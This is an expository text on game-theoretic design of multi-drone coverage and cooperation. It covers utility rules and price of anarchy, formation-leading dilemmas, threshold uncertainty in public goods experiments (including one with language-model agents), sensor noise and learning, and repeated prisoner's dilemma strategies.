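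Not knowing the terrain need not weaken a coverage guarantee. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (Meriaux, Wen and colleagues, 2025) considers robots that enter an unknown building and must end up seeing all of it between them while staying in contact. If the map is known in advance, (n + 2h − 4)/2 robots always suffice for a building with n corners and h interior blocks, all with right-angled walls. For 20 corners and two blocks, that is 10 robots. The paper's central planner stays within the same limit without the map by posting robots at corners that jut into the space as the robots discover them.

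### Coverage as a game

Robots have programmed objectives but no preferences of their own, as Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues point out in *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*. A designer can therefore give each drone a separate reward, chosen so that drones pursuing their own rewards serve the group. The advantage is that each drone then needs only local information, and the group needs no central planner.

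*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) analyzes how well drones can cover a set of areas when each chooses its own. Each drone picks one area from its own list of options, and the group's total is the value of all areas with at least one drone. When j drones are at an area worth v, each earns v × f(j), where f is the utility rule. An equal split is f(j) = 1/j. The marginal-contribution reward is f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for j > 1, because a second drone adds nothing. A drone needs to know only the value of its own options and how many drones are at each.

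Every game of this kind is a potential game, meaning that a single number, the potential, rises or falls with a drone's own reward whenever that drone alone changes its choice. Here the potential is the sum, over all areas, of v × [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(j)]. If drones take turns improving their rewards, the potential rises until no drone can improve its reward by changing only its own choice, which is a Nash equilibrium.

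In the earlier example of two drones and areas worth 10 and 4, the drones reliably climb the potential, but its highest point is not the best outcome for the group. Under the equal split, the potential is 10 + 5 = 15 when both drones are at the better area and 10 + 4 = 14 when they spread out. The group's total is 10 in the first case and 14 in the second.

Under the marginal-contribution reward, the potential equals the group's total. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Game Based Distributed Decision Approach for Multi-agent Optimal Coverage Problem* that this still holds when each agent's reward subtracts its own energy use and the group's objective subtracts the energy use of all agents. Their test case is a satellite constellation, but the proof also applies to drones.

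Even so, the drones can get stuck. Suppose drone 1 can reach area X, worth 10, or area Y, worth 9, while drone 2 can reach X or a worthless area Z. The best plan sends drone 1 to Y and drone 2 to X, for a total of 19. But if drone 1 starts at X and drone 2 at Z, neither gains by moving alone. Drone 1's reward would fall from 10 to 9 if it moved to Y, and drone 2 would still get 0 if it moved to X, because drone 1 already covers it. The total therefore stays at 10. Giving each drone the full total as its reward would still leave them stuck, because drone 1's move alone would lower the total to 9 and drone 2's would leave it at 10. With this shared reward, both drones would prefer the outcome with 19, so this is a coordination failure inside a team problem.

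Splitting the reward equally lets the drones escape the poor outcome. Drone 2 now earns 5 by joining drone 1 at X, which halves drone 1's reward there, so drone 1 moves to Y. Competition over X therefore corrects the result here, although it causes the bad result in the first example.

| Total at the worst equilibrium | Both can reach areas worth 10 and 4 | Drone 1: X or Y; drone 2: X or Z |
|---|---|---|
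| **Equal split** | 10 of 14 | 19 of 19 |
| **Marginal-contribution reward** | 14 of 14 | 10 of 19 |

### What a designer can guarantee

A designer who has to fix the rule before seeing the map cannot have the best of both. Ramaswamy and colleagues turn this into exact guarantees over all possible maps, for equilibria in which no drone randomises. Let k be the largest number of drones that can choose the same area. If f never increases with j, then

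price of anarchy = 1 / (1 + χ),

where χ is the largest of the numbers j·f(j) − f(j + 1), for j from 1 to k − 1, and (k − 1)·f(k). They also calculate the price of stability, which is the value of the *best* equilibrium divided by the optimum. It equals the smallest value of 1 / (1 + (j − 1)·f(j)) for j from 1 to k.

For the marginal-contribution reward, χ is 1, so even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half the optimum. The price of stability is 1, so the optimum is always an equilibrium. For the equal split, both formulas give k/(2k − 1), which is two thirds when at most two drones can meet at an area and falls towards one half as k grows.

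The rule with the best worst-case guarantee, which Gairing found in 2009, lies between the two. If up to ten drones can share an area, two drones there get 41.8% of its value each and three get 25.4% each. When many drones can share an area, the rule guarantees 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. In the more general problem, where one position covers several areas and all agents choose from the same positions, even a central computer with complete information has no fast algorithm that guarantees more than this, unless P = NP.

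Gairing's rule, however, weakens the guarantee for the best equilibrium. For any rule that secures 63% in the worst equilibrium, there are maps on which even the best equilibrium reaches only about 63%. Any rule that always keeps the optimum as an equilibrium guarantees at most 50% in the worst one. Between these extremes, the formula for the tradeoff shows that raising the worst-case guarantee from 50% to 60% lowers the guarantee for the best equilibrium from 100% to 75%.

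This trade-off holds as long as drones know only their own options. Ramaswamy and colleagues remove it by giving each drone one more piece of information, roughly the value of the best area that nobody covers. Each drone compares the best area it could have to itself with the best uncovered area that it, or any drone linked to it, could reach. (One drone is linked to another if it occupies an area the other could choose, and links can form chains.) If the drone's own option is at least as good, it follows the marginal-contribution rule. If not, it follows Gairing's rule, which rewards it for moving into an occupied area and pushing another drone towards the gap.

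In the example with X, Y and Z, drone 2 has no good free area of its own, while Y lies uncovered. It therefore crowds into X, and drone 1 moves to Y. In the example with areas worth 10 and 4, either drone can fill the gap itself, so one leaves the shared area. Both groups reach the optimum, and the general guarantees combine the better halves:

| Rule, for large k | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
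|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 50% |
| Marginal-contribution reward | 50% | 100% |
| Gairing's rule | 63% | 63% |
| Switching rule with extra information | 63% | 100% |

The extra information has to be correct. In *The Risks and Rewards of Conditioning Noncooperative Designs to Additional Information*, Paccagnan and Marden find that a designer faces a trade-off between risk and reward when such information may be uncertain or unavailable.

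All this assumes that every drone can evaluate all of its options. When some cannot, a theorem by Marden that Iwase and colleagues use guarantees that every equilibrium is worth at least f/(n + f) of the optimum, where n is the number of drones and f is the smallest number that can evaluate any one location (not the utility rule). On some maps, an equilibrium is worth only f/n of the optimum. With ten drones, the guarantee falls from one half under full information to one third if five drones can evaluate each location, and to one eleventh if only one can.

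Many coverage methods set f to 1, the lowest case, by assigning each location to the nearest drone and letting each drone consider only the locations assigned to it. In buildings and other spaces with walls or gaps, one drone's move can also change which locations are nearest to drones far outside its neighbourhood, so a move that looks like an improvement locally can lower the total.

Iwase and colleagues restore the guarantee of one half without giving the drones full information. The drones pass around the reward and location of the worst-off drone, and the identity of the drone whose region would gain most from an additional one. Neighbours then rearrange themselves in pairs. If a pair's joint region could make good use of a third drone, they leave a gap for it on the side nearest the worst-off drone. As pairs repeat this, the gap moves towards a drone that contributes little in its current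 position.

In the simulations, the loss from the narrow view was smaller than the worst case allows. The nearest-drone method reached 84% to 96% of the value that a central planner found on eight of the nine kinds of map. On the ninth, a simple line of locations, it reached 52%, while the new method reached 90%. The new method needs few messages but a lot of computing, and a run with 192 locations and 20 drones took over three hours.

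### When the drones have a real dilemma

Xiang and colleagues' drones avoid a social dilemma only because they share the reward. In one simulated flight, the swarm split up when the pursuer came close. Three drones went one way, while the other five seemed to draw the pursuer away. A decoy does well under a shared reward because it receives the full benefit of what the others achieve at the target. If each drone instead received only its own evasion penalty and the reward for its own time at a target, the decoy would take the penalty and get no reward for helping the others. Each drone would then do better if another drone were the decoy.

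Separate owners could produce this situation, since a company has little reason to pay for its drone to protect a competitor's. Separate batteries alone do not produce it. Energy use counts against each of Feng and colleagues' satellites individually, but their interests stay aligned because each is also rewarded for everything it adds to the group's coverage. Interests conflict when a drone's energy use counts against it but it is not rewarded for the benefit it creates for others.

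Leading a formation is a simple case. Three drones each gain 2 from flying in formation, but only if one of them leads, and leading reduces that drone's payoff by 3. A drone that leads therefore gets 2 − 3 = −1. If it doesn't lead, it gets 0 when no other drone leads and 2 when another does. So nobody leads and all three get 0, although with one leader their combined payoff would have been 6 − 3 = 3.

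For a single flight, the lone leader would rather have no formation at all. If the drones rotate, each leads once in three turns and follows twice, which brings −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, or 1 a turn. All three are better off than before. But each drone can also skip its turn:

| Payoff over three turns | Neither other drone takes its turn | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes its own turn to lead** | −1 | 1 | 3 |
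| **Skips it** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Skipping always pays 1 more, and if all three skip, they are back at 0. This is a social dilemma in the strict sense, and it has the form of a public good problem, so neither better sensors nor faster processors would remove it. (Longer play might, if the drones can check who has led.)

If leading costs 1, a drone that leads when nobody else will earns 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. If another drone leads, following earns 2, while leading as well earns 1. There are three equilibria without randomising, each with a different leader, so the drones only have to settle who leads. If they cannot see each other or agree on roles, they may have to choose at random. In the equilibrium where all three use the same odds, each leads with probability 0.29. Nobody leads on 35% of flights, and more than one drone leads on 21%. The average payoff per drone is 1, compared with 5/3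 when they agree on one leader. In this case, a radio message or a label on the fuselage would solve the problem.

More generally, suppose a formation of n drones is worth b to each drone, and leading it lowers the leader's payoff by c. If c is below b, the drones only need a volunteer. If c is above nb, the formation is not worth flying. The dilemma arises when c is between b and nb, a range that widens as n grows.

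### Do real formations have a costly lead?

Aerodynamics is the usual reason to expect a formation's leader to use more energy than its followers. A wing in flight leaves spinning air behind its tips, and just outside the tips that air rises. A bird or aircraft following in the rising air needs less power to stay up, while the leader gets little or no help. In NASA's flight tests with two F/A-18 jets in the early 2000s, the trailing jet burned up to about 18% less fuel.

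Northern bald ibis appear to share the lead. Voelkl, Portugal and colleagues (2015), in *Matching times of leading and following*, tracked 14 young birds as they migrated behind an ultralight aircraft. The birds spent about a third of their time in another bird's wake. Those that followed more also led more, and pairs balanced their time in each other's wake by swapping places often. The researchers conclude that the birds cooperate by taking turns. The evidence comes from a single flock of juveniles, and the researchers inferred the energy savings from the birds' positions rather than measuring them.

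These savings alone create a weaker dilemma than the one with three drones. The bird in front misses out on the saving but uses about as much energy as it would alone. If following saves s, birds in a pair that takes turns get s/2 each, while a bird that always leads gets 0, as do both birds in a pair that never forms up. In the notation of the payoff table, T = s, R = s/2 and P = S = 0, so there is greed but no fear. Leading makes a bird worse off than flying alone only if it brings some further burden, such as a detour to suit the others or the work of navigating.

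The aerodynamic argument holds for birds and fixed-wing aircraft at cruising speed, but not for Xiang and colleagues' quadrotors, which move at about 1 metre per second and stay up by blowing air downwards. At that speed there is hardly any rising air beside a drone for its neighbours to use, and a drone that flies below another gets pushed down. The argument might apply to fast rotorcraft, because a rotor moving forward fast leaves a wake more like a wing's. The simulated swarm also has no lead position. Its formation term measures only the shape, and its reward has no term for energy. For slow quadrotors, any disadvantage to leading would have to come from something else, such as a radar that only the front drone runs, or the risk of meeting the pursuer first.

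## How uncertainty about payoffs creates a dilemma or removes one

The drones in the formation examples knew what each choice would earn them. Drones that do not know this have to act on average payoffs across the games they might be in, and those averages can define a game that differs from all of them. Uncertainty can therefore turn a coordination problem into a social dilemma, or a social dilemma into a coordination problem.

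### An unknown threshold

Suppose ten drones share a base and a wildfire is moving towards it. Each drone can drop up to 20 loads of water, and each load lowers that drone's payoff by 1. The fire stops if the ten drop enough loads between them; otherwise the base burns and each drone loses 20. The number of loads needed is the threshold, and threshold uncertainty means not knowing that number.

If the drones know that the threshold is 100, dropping ten loads each is an equilibrium, because a drone that drops one load fewer saves 1 and loses 20. Dropping nothing is also an equilibrium, since no drone can stop the fire alone. All ten drones prefer the first equilibrium, so they only have to coordinate on it. Barrett makes the same point about countries facing a climate catastrophe in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, arguing that when the net benefit of avoiding the catastrophe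 is high enough, the threat of it is enough to make countries keep the agreement.

Now let the threshold lie anywhere between 95 and 105 with equal odds. Within that range, each extra load lowers the chance of disaster by one tenth. This saves the drone that drops it 20/10 = 2 in expected loss, at a cost of 1, so dropping all 105 loads is still an equilibrium. (Dropping nothing is still the other one.)

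If the threshold lies between 50 and 150, an extra load lowers the chance of disaster by at most one hundredth. This saves the drone that drops it at most 0.2 and costs it 1, so each drone does better to drop nothing, whatever the others do. But the same load can save the ten drones 2 in total, which is more than it costs. All ten therefore drop nothing and lose 20 each, when they would have lost only 15 each if every drone had dropped 15 loads. This is a social dilemma in the strict sense, even though the average threshold is still 100.

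For a range of width w, a load is worth 20/w to the drone that drops it. Full provision is therefore an equilibrium as long as 20/w is at least 1, which puts the dividing line at a range of 20. To the whole group, the load is worth 200/w, so full provision remains the best joint plan up to a range of 200. Between 20 and 200, the drones are in a dilemma. In general, if each agent stands to lose X, a unit of effort costs c, and each unit also brings every agent a direct benefit b, the dividing line is

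φ = X / (c − b).

The number of agents does not appear in this formula, but a unit is worth more to a larger group. As the group grows, there are therefore more levels of uncertainty at which agents hold back effort that would have been worthwhile.

Either repair from the two-part test would work here. If the drones learned the threshold before taking off, each could drop a tenth of the loads needed, which is 10 on average. If they shared one reward, they would drop all 150 loads without knowing the threshold.

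Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, at least for drones that maximise their average payoff. If each drone would lose either 10 or 30 in the fire, with equal odds, the expected loss is still 20 and every figure above stays the same.

### Testing the dividing line

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested both predictions with people. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that groups could avoid a catastrophe even when the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they compared five ranges for the threshold's location, reusing the groups from 2012 for the narrowest and the widest.

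In Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each range. Each player could contribute up to 10 cheap chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 expensive chips costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. A group had at most 100 cheap chips, so it needed expensive ones to be safe. With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the dividing line is a range of 15.8.

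After five practice rounds in changing groups, each group played once for money. Players first proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to give.

| Threshold (equal odds within the range) | Range | Chips needed to be safe | Mean chips given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145–155 | 10 | 155 | 154 | 4 groups safe, 6 with a 30–80% chance |
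| 140–160 | 20 | 160 | 117 | No group had a chance |
| 135–165 | 30 | 165 | 113 | No group had a chance |
| 100–200 | 100 | 200 | 77 | One group had a 7% chance |

Success broke down when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20, as the theory predicts. Talking did not help groups facing the wider ranges. Across the five conditions, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.8 chips, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. The share of players who gave at least what they had pledged fell from 98% with a known threshold to 18% at the widest range.

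The theory is less accurate about how much people give beyond the line. It predicts that they will give nothing, but the players gave between 77 and 117 chips per group. Part of the reason is probably that giving a cheap chip cost a player only 5 cents on balance and brought the group 50. Giving also kept falling as the range widened from 30 to 100, although the incentive to give an expensive chip was already too weak at 20.

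The collapse fits a change in incentives better than a bias in how people judge uncertainty. In earlier experiments, people who shared a resource of unknown size tended to overestimate it and ask for too much, especially when the range of possible sizes was wide. Barrett and Dannenberg note that researchers usually attribute this to biases in how people perceive uncertainty. But those earlier effects were significant only for very large increases in the range, whereas in this experiment, doubling a narrow range from 10 to 20 was enough to reduce groups' chance of safety from good to none. A bias may still account for some of the gradual decline at wider ranges.

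### Unknown odds

The students knew that every value within the range was equally likely. In many real cases, nobody knows the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) compared the two conditions with 300 students in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell below the threshold, its members lost 90% of the money they had kept.

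One set of groups knew that the threshold was €120. For the others, it was a multiple of €20 between €0 and €240. Some of these groups knew the odds, which were either equal or highest in the middle. To create ambiguity for the rest, the experimenters set the odds by having a student in another room spread 50 balls over the possible thresholds however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. In a second version, the experimenters added balls chosen by the players to a distribution that was highest in the middle.

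All ten groups with the known threshold gave at least €120. Two of ten groups did so in each condition with known odds, one of ten did so under the milder ambiguity, and none did so when the other student had set the odds. Players in every condition had proposed group totals of around €120, so the groups facing an uncertain threshold had similar plans but mostly did not carry them out.

Groups that did not know the odds gave slightly less at the start, and their totals depended heavily on how much they gave early on. The group that gave the least in the experiment, €26 in total, had opened with €6. Among the groups whose odds came from the other student, the best one opened with €14 and reached €118. Early giving also predicted later giving when players knew that all thresholds were equally likely, but not when they knew that the middle ones were more likely. Players with little idea of the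 target seem to have been guided by each other's contributions.

Dannenberg and colleagues describe the task as one of coordination in every condition with known odds, because the best joint total is an equilibrium. That equilibrium appears to depend on the game having ten rounds. Suppose that players choose their whole contribution at once, all thresholds are equally likely, and everyone gives €20. The total of €120 is enough for 7 of the 13 possible thresholds, and each player expects to take home about €11.70. A player who gives nothing lowers the total to €100, which is enough for 6 of the 13, and expects €20.60. With a threshold known to be €120, the same player would take home €4 instead of €20, so the temptation to give nothing comes from the uncertainty. Only the others' reactions in later rounds could make giving nothing unprofitable when the threshold is uncertain.

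### Warnings that arrive halfway

If a narrow threshold range restores cooperation, better forecasts might too. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this in almost the same game with 240 people in Australia. After five rounds, some groups received an unexpected warning that the threshold lay in a narrower range than they had been told.

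| What the players knew about the threshold | Mean total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised giving in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss was also higher, 61% against 42%, but this difference was not statistically significant with ten groups per condition. The wide warning did not significantly change either measure.

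Uncertainty lowers the chance of success even for a group that cooperates perfectly, so these percentages need careful interpretation. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240, the best joint plan is to give $106.67, which succeeds only 44% of the time. The groups that never received a warning gave about $101 and had a 42% chance, although self-interest in a single choice would have led them to give about $11 in total. They were close to the best joint plan, so most of their disadvantage compared with the groups that knew the threshold came directly from not knowing it, and little came from free-riding.

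After the wide warning, the best joint plan was to give $156, which guaranteed success, but the groups hardly changed what they gave. After the narrow warning, $132, or $22 per player, would have made them safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Many seem to have aimed for the middle of the range, $120, which leaves an even chance of disaster.

In the one-shot game in Magdeburg, the narrow range of 145–155 increased cooperation far more. It extended only about 3% either side of its midpoint, compared with 10% for the narrow warning, and players knew it from the start. Both experiments suggest that a forecast has to be precise to have much effect, but they cannot establish how precise.

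### Language-model agents with a known target

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with language-model agents. The target was always 120 units, and they varied the probability that a group that missed it would lose everything. They tested five models over 3,950 games. Some groups had six copies of one model, some mixed two models, and others paired one agent with five partners that followed fixed rules.

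An agent that gives its fair share, 20 of its 40 units, keeps the other 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody gives anything, each agent keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of catastrophe. The group therefore does best by giving nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units when p is above one half.

When all six agents were copies of one model, four of the five models gave about the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where a contribution is a loss that helps nobody. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at zero risk and its usual share at every other level. People who had earlier played under these rules were more responsive to the risk: half of their groups met the target when it was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

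A very risk-averse agent might give the fair share at a low risk, but not at zero risk. Part of the explanation is that the prompt never told the agents what they were playing for. When the researchers added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave the fair share at both 10% and 90%. With that addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contribution to the level of risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

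The agents' limited ability to calculate payoffs does not fully explain this. When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified which plan had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions did not. What such agents work out about the stakes may have little influence on what they do.

Players who give exactly their fair share also leave no margin for another player giving less. Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but groups of five copies of it and one copy of Qwen3-235B reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

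Huynh and colleagues did not make the threshold uncertain, so it is an open question how these agents would behave on either side of the dividing line. Agents with such fixed habits might well keep giving when it is in their interest to stop. They might also fail to raise their contributions to cover the upper end of the threshold's range. Six agents that give 20 each would miss a threshold between 108 and 132 half the time.

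### When uncertainty helps

Not knowing the threshold can also make agents give more. Suppose each of the ten drones would lose 300 instead of 20 if the base burned. With a known threshold of 100, dropping nothing is still an equilibrium, because a single drone can carry only 20 loads. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 200, every load lowers the chance of disaster by 1/200, which saves the drone that drops it 1.5, more than the 1 it gives up. Each drone then drops all 20 loads whatever the others do. This removes the equilibrium in which no drone drops anything, though each drone now gives 20 instead of the 10 that would have been enough on average. Dannenberg and colleagues cite a more general result from McBride (2006) that widening the range raises contributions if the stakes are high enough and lowers them if the stakes are low.

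In that example, uncertainty removes a coordination failure. It can also remove a real dilemma if agents cannot tell whether they are in one. Suppose two drones are equally likely to face the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 or a stag hunt with R = 6, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

If both drones know which game they are playing, they defect in the prisoner's dilemma and get 1 each. In the stag hunt, they can cooperate and get 6 each, so they average at most 3.5 across the two games. If neither knows, they have to act on the average payoffs, which are R = 4.5, T = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. A drone that expects its partner to cooperate then does better by cooperating too, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium worth 4.5 to each.

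An earlier example mixed the same prisoner's dilemma with a milder stag hunt and had the opposite result because the two stag hunts differ in T − R, what a drone gains by defecting on a cooperator. This gain is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the milder stag hunt, so the average is positive and the drones defect in both games. In the present stag hunt it is −3, so the average is −0.5 and the drones can cooperate in both games. With these payoffs, not knowing which game they are in removes the dilemma as long as the probability of the prisoner's dilemma is at most 60%.

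The drones still have to coordinate, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Coordination is also harder than in the stag hunt alone, because a drone should cooperate in the mixed game only if it estimates at least a two-thirds probability that its partner will cooperate, compared with one quarter in the stag hunt.

If only drone 1 can tell the games apart, it defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt. Drone 2 then does best by always cooperating, which gets it 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the stag hunt, an average of 3. Always defecting would get it 1 and 3, an average of 2. Drone 1 averages 5.5.

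| Average payoffs (drone 1, drone 2) | Drone 2 can tell the games apart | Drone 2 cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone 1 can tell the games apart** | 3.5, 3.5 | 5.5, 3 |
| **Drone 1 cannot** | 3, 5.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

### Noisy sensors and learning agents

Suppose each drone's sensor indicates the wrong game with probability ν, independently of the other drone's sensor. Most sensors fall between ν = 0, where the sensor is always right, and ν = 0.5, where it carries no information.

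At low noise, the drones do best to follow their sensors, cooperating when they read "stag hunt" and defecting when they read "prisoner's dilemma". But they now sometimes misread the game, and mistakes in the stag hunt greatly reduce their payoffs. Always cooperating becomes an equilibrium only when a "prisoner's dilemma" reading is likely enough to be wrong. Let ν be the probability that it is wrong. If the partner always cooperates, cooperating after that reading brings 3(1 − ν) + 6ν and defecting brings 5(1 − ν) + 3ν. These payoffs are equal at ν = 0.4, so always cooperating becomes an equilibrium at that point.

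| Chance of a wrong reading | Both follow their sensors | Both always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.2 | 2.96 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.4 | 2.54 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | not an equilibrium | 4.5 |

Slightly worse sensors therefore hurt both drones, but much worse sensors can help them. Following the sensors is no longer an equilibrium once noise reaches about 0.45. Between 0.40 and 0.45, the drones may end up with a payoff of 4.5, about 2.5, or 1 if both always defect.

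Equilibria like these were already known, but agents that learn by trial and error might not find them. Barfuss and Mann simulated two learners in such a mixture of games, with different payoffs from those above. The learners have no information about noise or probabilities. Each treats its reading as the true state, estimates how well each action does after each reading, and gradually shifts towards the better action. Barfuss and Mann varied the noise from 0 to 0.5 and started the learners from 100 random policies at each level.

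The results follow the same pattern. With perfect readings, both learners came to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, they mostly came to cooperate, though some starting policies led to mutual defection. As noise rose, the average reward first fell because the learners kept the same policies and so sometimes defected in what was really a stag hunt. Above a critical level of noise, cooperating after either reading became stable, and learners that reached this policy earned an average of 5. In a small range of noise, the final reward could be 0, about 2 or 5. At high noise, only 0 and 5 were possible, so some starting policies still ended in mutual defection. Learning took longest near the critical level of noise.

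When only one learner's readings were noisy, the two no longer both benefited. A little noise reduced that learner's reward but not the other's. With a lot of noise, it cooperated after either reading, while the other still defected in the prisoner's dilemma and earned more than 5. In the drone example, a drone whose partner always knows the game should also switch earlier, cooperating after every reading once the noise reaches 0.25, because it has little to gain by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma when its partner defects there too.

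The evidence comes from one small game, and the learning model is idealised. The model averages over infinitely many rounds before each policy change, so it leaves out the random fluctuations that come from small samples. *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023) lists a 2023 paper by Barfuss and Meylahn on how such fluctuations in learning can promote cooperation. Noise can also harm learners. In a single-agent task in the 2022 paper, uninformative observations trapped some learners in a cycle with almost the worst possible reward.

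### Why this does not contradict Blackwell's theorem

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell seems to rule out such benefits. It implies that a single rational decision maker can never do worse, on average, with a more informative signal, because it can always ignore the extra information.

Blackwell's theorem holds for each drone as long as the other's behaviour stays fixed. If drone 2 always cooperates, learning which game they are playing raises drone 1's average payoff from 4.5 to 5.5. If drone 2 already knows the game and acts on it, learning it too raises drone 1's average from 3 to 3.5. Drone 1 loses when drone 2 learns the game, because drone 2 then defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem does not cover this loss, since it is only about the value of an agent's own information.

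Both drones would be better off if they agreed to ignore their sensors, but neither has a reason to keep such an agreement. The average payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which looking is defection, with T = 5.5, R = 4.5, P = 3.5 and S = 3. If sensors are free, each drone does better with one whatever the other does, so both end up with 3.5. Barfuss and Mann similarly conclude that maintaining uncertainty that solves a dilemma may require an outside authority that controls the flow of information, or an environment that hides the state from everyone, because competing agents are unlikely to stay ignorant by themselves.

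In a team problem, by contrast, better information cannot lower the value of the best joint plan. If the two drones shared one reward, they could act as a single decision maker and cooperate in both games, with or without sensors, for an average of 4.5 each. When agents with a shared reward do worse with more information, they have failed to find the best plan or to carry it out.

Seeing less can help even a single learner. In another task, Barfuss and Mann had one agent harvest a resource that grows back, and made some neighbouring stock levels look the same to it. Most of these coarser views reduced what the agent earned, but a few raised it by around 1%. With those few, the agent behaved as if it cared more about the future than it did. Blackwell's theorem did not apply here either, because the agent was not an ideal planner.

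### Not knowing one's place in a sequence

Agents that act one after another may know the payoffs but not how many others will react to what they do. Economists call this *position uncertainty*, and it can also support cooperation. In the earlier example of drones that share a map, flying a sweep takes 3 from a drone's own payoff and adds 2 to every drone's, including its own. In a version with five drones, they decide in turn, and each sees only the two decisions before its own. Each flies if every drone it sees has flown, and otherwise stays on the ground.

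A drone that knows it is last can't influence any others, so it does better by a net 1 if it doesn't fly. The fourth drone can foresee this and has no reason to fly either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier drone, back to the first. But a drone that sees two sweeps and does not know its position could be third, fourth or fifth, so on average one more drone will decide after it. Flying is worthwhile because it loses a net 1 but can expect to gain 2 from the drones that follow its example. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) derives predictions of this kind for groups of five. Players who do not know their position are predicted to cooperate when both choices they see are cooperative, and cooperation is predicted to break down when either choice is a defection.

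## When agents cannot see what others did

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a drone gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator, however well it can see its partner. If the same two drones meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what it saw the other do, so defecting now can lower a drone's later payoffs. Better sensors can therefore resolve a real conflict of interest in repeated play without changing the rewards.

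### Permanent punishment and the chance of detection

Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a drone gives to a payoff one round ahead. It can also be the probability that another round follows. The drones must not know which round is last. If they did, neither would cooperate in that round, so neither would cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Cooperation fails in the same way among drones that decide in turn and know their place in the order.

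Suppose both drones cooperate until one of them detects a defection and announces it, and then both defect forever. A drone detects its partner's defection with probability d and never raises a false alarm. A drone that considers defecting can reason as follows:

- Defecting brings it T − R more in the current round.
- With probability d, the partner detects the defection, and the drone gets P instead of R in every later round. The weights on those rounds add up to δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ), so the expected loss is d(R − P)δ/(1 − δ).
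- With probability 1 − d, nothing changes, and the drone faces the same choice in the next round. If defecting once does not pay, defecting repeatedly does not pay either.

Cooperation is an equilibrium if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

δd / (1 − δ) ≥ (T − R) / (R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + d). If detection is certain, δ must be at least 0.5. If d is 0.1, δ must be at least about 0.91. When δ is the probability of another round, the drones must expect to play at least 1 + 1/d rounds, which is 2 rounds with certain detection, 11 with d = 0.1 and 101 with d = 0.01. If d is zero, no δ is high enough. The same holds for drones that take turns leading a formation, so they need some way to check who has led.

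### Tit-for-tat with errors

Permanent punishment works badly when drones make mistakes. If each drone misreads a cooperative move as a defection 1% of the time, two drones that never forgive will permanently stop cooperating after about 50 rounds on average. Akata and colleagues found that language-model agents often defect permanently after a single betrayal, as Ren, Fu and colleagues recount in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025).

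Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. A drone that follows it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. But two such drones go through a cycle:

1. Both cooperate and earn 3 each, until drone 1 misreads a move and defects.
2. Drone 2 copies the defection in the next round, while drone 1 copies drone 2's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping in this way, so each earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5.
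3. Another error ends the alternation. If it turns a defection into cooperation, both drones cooperate again. If it turns cooperation into a defection, both defect and earn 1 each.
4. From mutual defection, the next error leads back to alternation.

If errors in both directions are equally likely, the drones spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25 a round, compared with 3 under constant mutual cooperation. Making errors rarer does not raise this long-run average, because the phases of alternation and mutual defection then last longer too.

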